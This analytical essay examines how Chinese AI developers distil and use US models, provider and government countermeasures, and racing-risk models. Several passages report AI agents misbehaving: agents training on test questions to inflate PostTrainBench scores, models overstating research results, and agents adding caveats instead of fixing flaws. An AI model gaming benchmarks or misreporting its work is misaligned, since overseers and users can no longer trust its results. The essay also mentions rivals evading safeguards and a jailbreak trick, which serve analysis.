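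| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | 47.0% | No teacher |
| s1-32B | 1,000 examples from Gemini, plus "Wait" | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

A smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored more than 25 points higher than one trained by reinforcement learning, even though DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. R1-Zero, a much larger DeepSeek model, learned to reason without a teacher model, but DeepSeek found that the success of reinforcement learning from scratch depended heavily on model size. A developer with only small models therefore probably needs a teacher model more than DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

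### What a rival loses when the provider hides the reasoning

Providers now hide or summarise reasoning traces, so a rival that cannot get round this has to learn mainly from answers. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers had the same teacher model answer each question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and trained students of five sizes on each set of responses.

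The largest student model scored 53.6% on open-ended mathematics problems after training on plain answers and 74.7% after training on reasoning traces as well, compared with the teacher's 92.1%. The 21-point gain from traces probably overstates the effect of hiding them, because a rival would still get answers that the teacher had reached by reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that students trained on commercial models' reasoning summaries still gained some capability.

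Traces were 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them took more computing power. In most tests, a larger student trained on plain answers did at least as well with the same computing power. But students got most of the benefit of traces when only a quarter to a half of their examples contained them, so a rival short of chips could manage with fairly few.

Training on a badly chosen set of traces can also hurt a student's performance. Boizard and colleagues' smallest student scored 8.2% on general open-ended questions when trained on mathematical traces alone, compared with 31.8% when trained on plain answers to the same mathematics questions. The drop was much smaller for larger students. Someone at the rival company has to find and fix such problems, and a teacher's answers can't replace that research.

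### Estimates for large developers

The student models in these experiments were small and started far behind their teachers. Developers like Alibaba and Moonshot start with much stronger models, so they have less to gain from easy examples and need a teacher that can do things their own models cannot.

Anthropic says it tested distillation on the skills that the accused companies wanted, including coding, tool use and work that takes many steps, and found that it can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That is plausible, given s1's results with 1,000 examples. But Anthropic has not said which student model it trained, how many exchanges it used or how much the scores rose, so outsiders can't tell whether the result would hold for a student model close to Claude's level.

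Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, gives a rough outside estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion in the comparable stage of its training. Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax amount could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. He may underestimate the DeepSeek exchanges, since far fewer examples, if carefully selected, can teach a narrow skill, but a narrow skill would not change DeepSeek's overall position much.

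Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says developers mainly use it early in post-training, to give a model a first grasp of a new type of problem. Most of the work comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the teams behind leading open training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

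In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, similarly argues that Chinese companies would have alternatives if they lost access to US models. They could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as US developers already pay their own, though this would be slower and more expensive. They could also have a model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts. The essay identifies bottlenecks in reinforcement learning other than access to US models, such as building varied practice tasks without loopholes and scoring the attempts reliably.

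Alibaba and Zhipu allegedly gave Claude work close to those bottlenecks, on practice tasks and tests. If the essay is right about the bottlenecks, Claude's help with research may have been worth more to the two companies than its answers.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation gave a fourfold saving, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to 2.5-fold.

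The evidence for that guess is thin, by the essay's own account. Distilling R1 into Qwen models seems to have produced savings of several times on a graduate-level science test and hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test, so the size of the savings depends heavily on the test. Two broader comparisons point to smaller savings. Olmo 3 matched or beat similar open models after training on about a sixth as much text, and distillation was one of several causes. People who compared GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini did worse at recalling facts.

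### Models as research workers

Several tests have used models that any customer could buy, so their results apply fairly directly to a rival with API access. In the clearest, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of API credit and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

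The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half their API budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

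Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. But the agents mostly made errors of judgement, which a rival's own researchers could correct. A company could avoid many of these errors by choosing the questions itself, checking progress each morning and leaving the programming to the agent. The experiment is good evidence that a rival in mid-2026 could buy much of a researcher's work, though not a complete AI researcher.

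In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement with its best idea, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results, so a rival that relied on them would have to check their work.

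Post-training, the stage in which Zhipu allegedly used Claude, is a more routine kind of research. A benchmark called PostTrainBench has agents post-train small models, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the results. The untouched models averaged 7.5%, the best agent raised this to 23.2%, and human teams reached 51.1%. The agent therefore achieved just over a third of the human improvement:

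(23.2 − 7.5) ÷ (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 0.36

In September 2025, the same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about 0.06. The comparison is rough because the human teams worked in their own laboratories, while the agents had a fixed time limit. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions.

All these tests are somewhat out of date. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's capability ranking (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and none of the published results above comes from either model. Customers can probably buy better research help now than these tests measured.

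### Developers' reports about their own research

AI companies describe much greater help from their own models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention this. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

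Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's contribution grew quickly or he was describing something the October measurements did not capture.

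METR's assessment of Anthropic that same October is the most detailed outside estimate so far. METR thinks AI caused 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, which would mean that AI alone made the company about 1.8 times as fast as a year earlier. Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the doubling, which implies a factor below 1.5.

A customer would probably benefit less from the same model than these companies do, because the companies' staff can use it openly with all their code and past experiments. A rival using fraudulent accounts has to split its work among them and start again when the provider closes one. Customers could buy access to GPT-5.6 Sol and ask it to post-train a model, as OpenAI did, but they would need their own chips and training software.

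### A worked example

Suppose a provider's model makes 40% of a rival's research work go three times faster. The other 60%, which includes waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. The rival's research as a whole then speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.36

Even if the model did its 40% instantly, the total speed-up would only be 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67.

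Now suppose the rival is eight months behind the provider, counted in months of work at the original pace. If the provider's pace doesn't change, the rival gains 0.36 months on it every month and catches up in

8 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 22 months

But the provider uses its own models too. If they make its research 1.5 times faster, the provider gains about 0.14 months of work on the rival every month, and after 22 months its lead has grown from eight months of work to 11. To keep the lead from growing, the rival would have to use the model for half of its research instead of 40%.

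These figures still overstate the effect of the provider's model, because the rival has models of its own. If its own model could speed up the same 40% of its research 2.5 times, its research would already be 1.32 times faster without access. Switching to the provider's model would add less than 4%. If the provider's pace didn't change, the rival would catch up in 22 months instead of 25.

The benefit would be larger if the provider's model could do jobs that the rival's model can't do at all, or if the rival used the provider's model to make its own next model better at research. No published test measures the size of either effect for the accused companies.

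### Catching up with the teacher and passing it

Distillation brings a rival's model closer to the provider's in one step instead of steadily speeding up the rival's progress. The rival can repeat this whenever the provider releases a better model, but copying alone always leaves it behind because it has to train on the new model's answers. Even if it starts collecting them on the day of the release, as MiniMax nearly did, three months of training would mean matching that model three months late at best. By then, the provider may have a better one.

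The experiments fit this limit. The s1 model solved one fewer AIME problem than Gemini, DeepSeek's distilled students all scored below R1 on AIME, and every student in Boizard and colleagues' main comparison scored below its teacher. But DeepSeek deliberately left out reinforcement learning after distillation, a step that it expected to improve the students substantially and that developers training a commercial model would include.

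A model distilled from a stronger one can surpass it by then learning from its own attempts. Lambert's example is a Claude Sonnet model that was at one time ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus. He attributes much of that lead to distillation from internal versions of Opus. An outside rival could do something similar by starting from Claude's answers and then improving on them with its own training, but it would still need enough chips for the second step.

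Release dates don't show whether distillation has sped up Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Chinese companies could lag like this because they rely on distillation and can only follow the models they distill from, or because they distill nothing and have fewer chips.

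The gap also varies by skill and period. Epoch AI found that the most capable models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind in early 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

### The dispute over China's progress

US officials have made the strongest claims about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote to federal agencies in April 2026 that it lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that such models rest on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, which implies that he doubts they do match. A model can do well on popular tests and still be weaker in ordinary use. Gudibande and colleagues' student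 models had the opposite problem, pleasing users while failing the tests.

An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, Reuters reported in November 2026 (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a critic of China who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, makes a weaker claim than the official, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

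Toner told senators in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow US companies so quickly. She considers other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other ways of obtaining US technology. Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial, citing the Chinese companies' published work on reinforcement learning as evidence of their own skill.

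Toner's view fits the public evidence best. Companies would hardly run thousands of fake accounts if the answers were useless, but R1-Zero's results suggest that a capable developer can make substantial progress without a teacher model. The unnamed official may have seen intelligence that supports the stronger claim, but the US government has not published any measurement of the benefit.

The US security agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 also looks doubtful. Lambert thinks the two models came out too close together for training on Fable 5's outputs to have had any effect on K3, though it could help Moonshot's later models.

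ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rare comparison with developers that distill rivals' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). When Stan wrote in August 2026, ByteDance was the only major Chinese developer that Anthropic had not accused of distillation, and several smaller companies that Anthropic had accused had overtaken it.

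ByteDance reportedly banned distillation and fell behind DeepSeek and Moonshot, even though it is a much larger company. This is some evidence that distillation matters. Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro model performs relatively poorly for the computing power used to train it. However, it guesses the same about Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Musk has admitted that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok. ByteDance may have fallen behind because of its management, its choice of products or its training methods. It is also unclear whether every team obeyed the ban.

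The disagreement is partly about what the companies would do without access. The blog Interconnected predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. A developer that lost access to Claude could also learn from other Chinese companies' models, many of which anyone can download. Those models probably already contain some of what their makers took from Claude, so ending one company's direct access would not remove all the benefit.

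## Attempts by providers and governments to block distillation

Providers try to stop unauthorised distillation by refusing certain customers, looking for suspicious traffic, hiding their models' reasoning and keeping their strongest models off general sale. The US government has advised providers and threatened to sanction companies accused of distillation. Most of these measures target companies that collect training data in bulk, and do much less to stop a rival's engineers from using a coding agent for research.

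### Limits on who can buy access

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from a country it doesn't serve. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore can't become a customer, even though Anthropic serves Singapore. In principle the ban blocks all five uses of access, because a company without an account can't train on Claude's answers or ask it to fix code. But it doesn't apply to US rivals such as OpenAI and xAI.

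The limit also depends on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of accounts operating from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble but misses rivals that attract no suspicion. Checking everyone would catch more rivals but also put off more ordinary customers, a trade-off Toner described to senators in April 2026.

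### Looking for patterns across accounts

Providers can rarely detect distillation from a single request. Anyone might ask for a worked solution to a mathematics problem, but 10,000 such requests from 200 accounts opened in the same week would look suspicious. Anthropic examines metadata (information about a request other than its text) to find accounts that belong to reselling networks. It then tries to attribute them to one organisation so it can act against them all together. It also uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise attempts to extract a model's capabilities, and strengthened them when it launched Fable 5.

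The US security agencies recommend similar methods. According to SecureWorld, they advise providers to compare each account's payments with its usage, and to flag new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately instead of gradually.

Closing accounts may only interrupt a campaign. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

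Each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models, so providers can see more of a campaign by sharing information. Toner says that US companies already share some under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share to avoid breaking competition law. She wants the Justice Department to publish guidance on what is allowed. The lawyers have some reason to worry. Warning a competitor about a stolen payment card is ordinary fraud prevention, but an agreement among the three largest providers on which AI developers to refuse could look like a boycott.

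### Hiding the reasoning

Users now see a summary of Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude has already reasoned. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic has also strengthened the isolation between its models.

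These measures make Claude's outputs less useful for training, but a student model can still learn from answers and summaries. They do almost nothing to prevent other uses, such as grading answers or repairing training scripts, because the rival needs only the score or the working script. They also affect honest customers, who can't see exactly how Claude reached an answer. Some may have to rewrite software that edits old messages to save space.

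### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could also change its model's text so that a student learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model normally gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The new method favours words that would harm a student trained on them:

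new weight of a word = teacher's probability × e^(λ × harm)

The program divides each weight by the total to get the new probabilities. The provider chooses λ, which sets how strongly the method interferes.

The provider estimates the harm by using a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. It calculates how to change the stand-in's weights to make that model worse at, for example, mathematics, and shifts them slightly in that direction. Words that become more likely after the shift get a high harm score, because training on them would push a student's weights the same way.

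Suppose the teacher is choosing between "thus", "so" and a wrong number, with harm scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Next word | Normal probability | With λ = 1 | With λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thus" | 60% | 47% | 13% |
| "so" | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| A wrong number | 2% | 4% | 24% |

The method mostly swaps one harmless word for another at the lower setting, but at the higher setting the teacher model makes a mistake about a quarter of the time.

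Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters. Students trained on the altered traces scored much lower than those trained on ordinary ones, even at settings where the teacher lost little accuracy. The stand-in and the student came from different model families, so a provider may not need to know which model a rival is training.

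Stronger settings harmed the student more but also made the teacher less accurate, so a provider that used the method on all its traffic would give every user less accurate answers. It would also have to run the stand-in model twice for every word. The experiment used small models and mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence about how the method would work against a large developer that collects coding work.

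### Keeping the strongest models off general sale

Anthropic reports no attempts on its restricted Mythos models, which is consistent with withholding being effective, although the company can report only the attempts it notices. Withholding a model guards against all five uses, by US rivals as well as Chinese ones, but it also denies the model to paying customers. The protection may also be incomplete, because if Anthropic trains a model for general sale on Mythos's outputs, a rival can distil that model and gain some of Mythos's abilities indirectly.

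A provider can instead sell a strong model but restrict what it does in dangerous subjects. Zhipu stopped using Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, after Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Zhipu's switch to other models is some of the best public evidence that a safeguard can stop a distiller, though the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the safeguard. The switch also illustrates that protecting one model well achieves little while others remain available. One of the substitutes was an older Anthropic model, so Anthropic could have closed part of the gap on its own.

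### Which uses the defences reach

The table assumes that each defence works as the provider intends.

| Defence | Uses it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits by country and ownership | All five | Rivals in countries the provider serves |
| Identity checks | All five | Accounts that attract no suspicion |
| Classifiers and traffic patterns | Training on outputs, grading and reselling, when done in bulk | Coding, research and benchmarking on a small scale |
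| Information sharing | The same uses as classifiers | Activity that no provider has noticed |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Training on reasoning traces | Any use that needs only the answer |
| Antidistillation sampling | Training on outputs | The other four uses |
| Keeping a model off general sale | All five | Models that remain on sale |

Suppose 20 engineers at a rival developer use a coding agent to build the training system for their company's next model, and each sends it 200 requests a day. Together they generate 4,000 exchanges a day, about 0.13% of Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million. Their requests all differ, and they resemble those of any busy software team.

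A provider could screen requests by content, for example by using a classifier to flag code that trains large language models. But universities, start-ups and banks train models too, and the providers' terms allow many kinds of training. The provider would have to infer a model's size and purpose from fragments of code. For this use, knowing the customer's identity is probably more helpful than studying its traffic.

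### Signs that the defences slow rivals

In late November 2026, a Reuters report gave the first detailed evidence that the defences were delaying a Chinese model. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, that month but had not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

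This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from a US provider, but it rests on one anonymous person, who didn't estimate how much of the delay the safeguards caused. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-weight model match models three or four times its size. If so, Zhipu can still make progress without the larger model.

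Access to chips may matter more from now on. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in foreign data centres. The same person said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Because the rule and the defences against distillation arrived so close together, it will be hard to tell how much of any later slowdown the defences caused.

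### The White House memo and the joint advisory

By July 2026 the US government had decided that distillation was a policy problem as well as a technical one. When asked that month which it was, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "definitely a technical issue", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

In his memo of 23 April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. He said the government would share intelligence about them with US AI companies and help the companies develop defences, as Axios reported. Uren (2026), in a security newsletter published by Lawfare, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers, because it only offered help to the victims.

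The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, but not SenseTime or Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accuses. The agencies accuse StepFun, another Chinese developer, of using Claude and GPT-5 models to improve its Step 4 model.

The agencies say the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. The difference between awareness and direction matters for policy because Beijing could more easily stop a programme it ran than activity it only knew about.

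The advisory is non-binding guidance. It calls for better detection and for model providers, cloud companies and the services that route requests between them to share intelligence. SecureWorld points out that it does not say who would organise this sharing or what legal protection participants would have, so the competition-law problem Toner identified in April remains unresolved.

### Proposed sanctions

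On 22 April the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the vote was unanimous.

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, is a similar bill that Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced with two colleagues on 5 August. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of attackers. Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the department would also have to put the companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations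 that need a licence to receive US technology. The president would have to freeze the companies' property in the United States, but could waive the penalties by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

The bill defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities, without permission, in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such use. Grading and training on outputs clearly fit this definition. Having Claude debug a training script might fit too, since the script helps to develop another model, but it is debatable whether a repaired script counts as an extracted capability. Benchmarking probably falls outside the definition.

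Because the bill relies on terms of use, a breach of contract that might win a provider only modest damages in court could lead to a freeze on the customer's US property. The bill also covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, not just those from China or Russia, so on a literal reading it could apply to a French university that distilled Claude without permission. It does not cover US companies, so if xAI and Moonshot distilled Claude in the same way, the bill would punish only Moonshot.

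In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues for changing the House bill so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The Center for Data Innovation also warns that state-backed companies might accept sanctions and carry on. Zhipu's history supports that warning. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, for other reasons, and the company has released several strong models since. Because Zhipu is already on the list, the property freeze would be the only new sanction it faced.

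The Senate referred the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and it appears to still be there in early December 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The House bill does not seem to have become law either. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to enact that bill and pursue Entity List sanctions. A milder bipartisan bill, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

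The administration threatened sanctions in July but does not appear to have imposed any over distillation. Zhou found in mid-October that it had added no company to the Entity List for distillation. The November chip rule hurts some of the same developers, but it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything.

### China's replies

China has rejected each accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web.

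On 27 July, days after the US threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused many US AI companies of distilling Chinese models while developing their own, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The accusation is probably true, but the conduct it describes differs from what the US companies complain about. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation, so a US company can train on R1's outputs without using a false name or breaching a contract.

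When it rejected the advisory on 9 September, the ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and of applying a double standard to a technique that US companies use too, Chen and Li report. It did not specify the countermeasures it threatened. The charge of a double standard has some merit, since the US government has not threatened xAI with sanctions despite Musk's admission about how it trained Grok.

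Sanctions could also harm diplomacy. The July threats risked undoing efforts to start talks between the U.S. and China on AI, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026).

### False positives and secretly altered answers

Any system that detects distillers will also flag honest customers, and there are far more honest customers to flag. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag

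5,000 × 0.95 = 4,750 distillers

995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950 honest customers

About two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The provider could require stronger evidence before acting. If that cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% but caught only 60% of the distillers, the provider would flag about 100 honest customers and 3,000 distillers, and miss another 2,000 distillers.

The advisory from US security agencies suggests that providers alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. According to SecureWorld, the options include reasoning less thoroughly, using a different but correct line of reasoning, and changing the style. The agencies want secrecy because a distiller that knew about the change could work around it. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that they recommend this only for requests that providers judge malicious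 with high confidence.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. A customer whose account the provider has closed can complain, but a hospital or an engineering firm that gets worse answers may never notice or find out why. The Next Web objects that the government is encouraging companies to secretly give worse answers to people they suspect but have proved nothing against. Now that the advisory is public, any heavy user who gets a disappointing answer may wonder whether the provider made it worse deliberately. Changing the style or choosing another correct explanation would be much easier to defend than reducing the quality of the reasoning, since a customer flagged by mistake would lose little.

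The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. Otherwise an evaluator might test a degraded model and report that the real one is less capable, and possibly less dangerous, than it is. To tell them, providers have to know who the evaluators are. A rival's safety team may be running a useful test, but it also sends many systematic requests, so a provider could easily mistake its work for distillation.

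### Toner's warning against a narrow focus

Toner accepts that unauthorised distillation is a serious concern, but she told senators that measures aimed only at it could do more harm than good. Nobody knows how well providers can defend against distillation. A rule that restricted how US companies offer their products would drive away customers, and staff who look for distillers have less time to look for people using the same models for cyberattacks.

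She also pointed to other ways rivals could get the same material. Two weeks before the hearing, hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US AI companies. Much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. A rival that obtained such data would not need to spend months collecting answers through an API, and classifiers on the API would not detect the theft.

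Toner therefore prefers measures such as sharing intelligence, monitoring for all kinds of misuse, vetting staff and improving companies' computer security, which also protect against other threats. These measures also suit the problem of rivals using models for research help. An investigator looking for stolen accounts and disguised customers may find a small team that uses Claude to build a rival model, whereas a filter designed to protect reasoning traces would let the team's coding requests through.

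## Whether a faster competitor makes AI more dangerous

Providers and US officials defend these measures partly on safety grounds. A rival that catches up with Anthropic or OpenAI takes business from them, but the claim that it also makes a disaster more likely needs further argument.

### The case that it does

If a provider's models speed up a rival's research more than they speed up the provider's own, the provider's lead over that rival shrinks. Nobody has measured how much access to these models helps a large developer.

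A smaller lead leaves less time for safety work. A developer that spends three months testing a model can still release it first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that in a close race companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the worst case, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies keep cutting their spending on safety until winning the race is barely worthwhile.

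A lead can also give other people time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox, who had access, fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a rival had been selling an equally strong model to anyone, attackers could have looked for the same bugs at the same time.

A lead over one rival gives a developer extra time only if no other rival is close behind. If Anthropic were 18 months ahead of every Chinese developer and three months ahead of OpenAI, it could delay a release by only three months without losing first place.

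Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-person race. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or move 1.5 steps and earn more immediately but face a higher chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. But the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one.

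The researchers found these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Being ahead didn't make players more cautious if they had just taken a risk themselves. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. If the result applies to companies, access that helps a rival keep up might make the leader take more risks and the rival take fewer.

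The last premise is that the rival may be less careful than the leader. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for the US models it tested.

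That is a large difference, but it concerns protection against misuse by customers. It is weak evidence of how carefully DeepSeek supervises models that help with its own research, which is the main worry about automating AI research.

### The model in Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the argument about margins a simple mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

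score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the public-information case, every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to undercut it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore gains nothing by competing as long as

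s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ ÷ e, capped at 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the second team's is 0.5 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. That would give it nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, so that the second team could match its score only by taking no precautions, which guarantees a disaster. If API access then raises the second team's capability to 0.7, the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1.

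| Enmity | Leader's safety, lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.4 | 60% |
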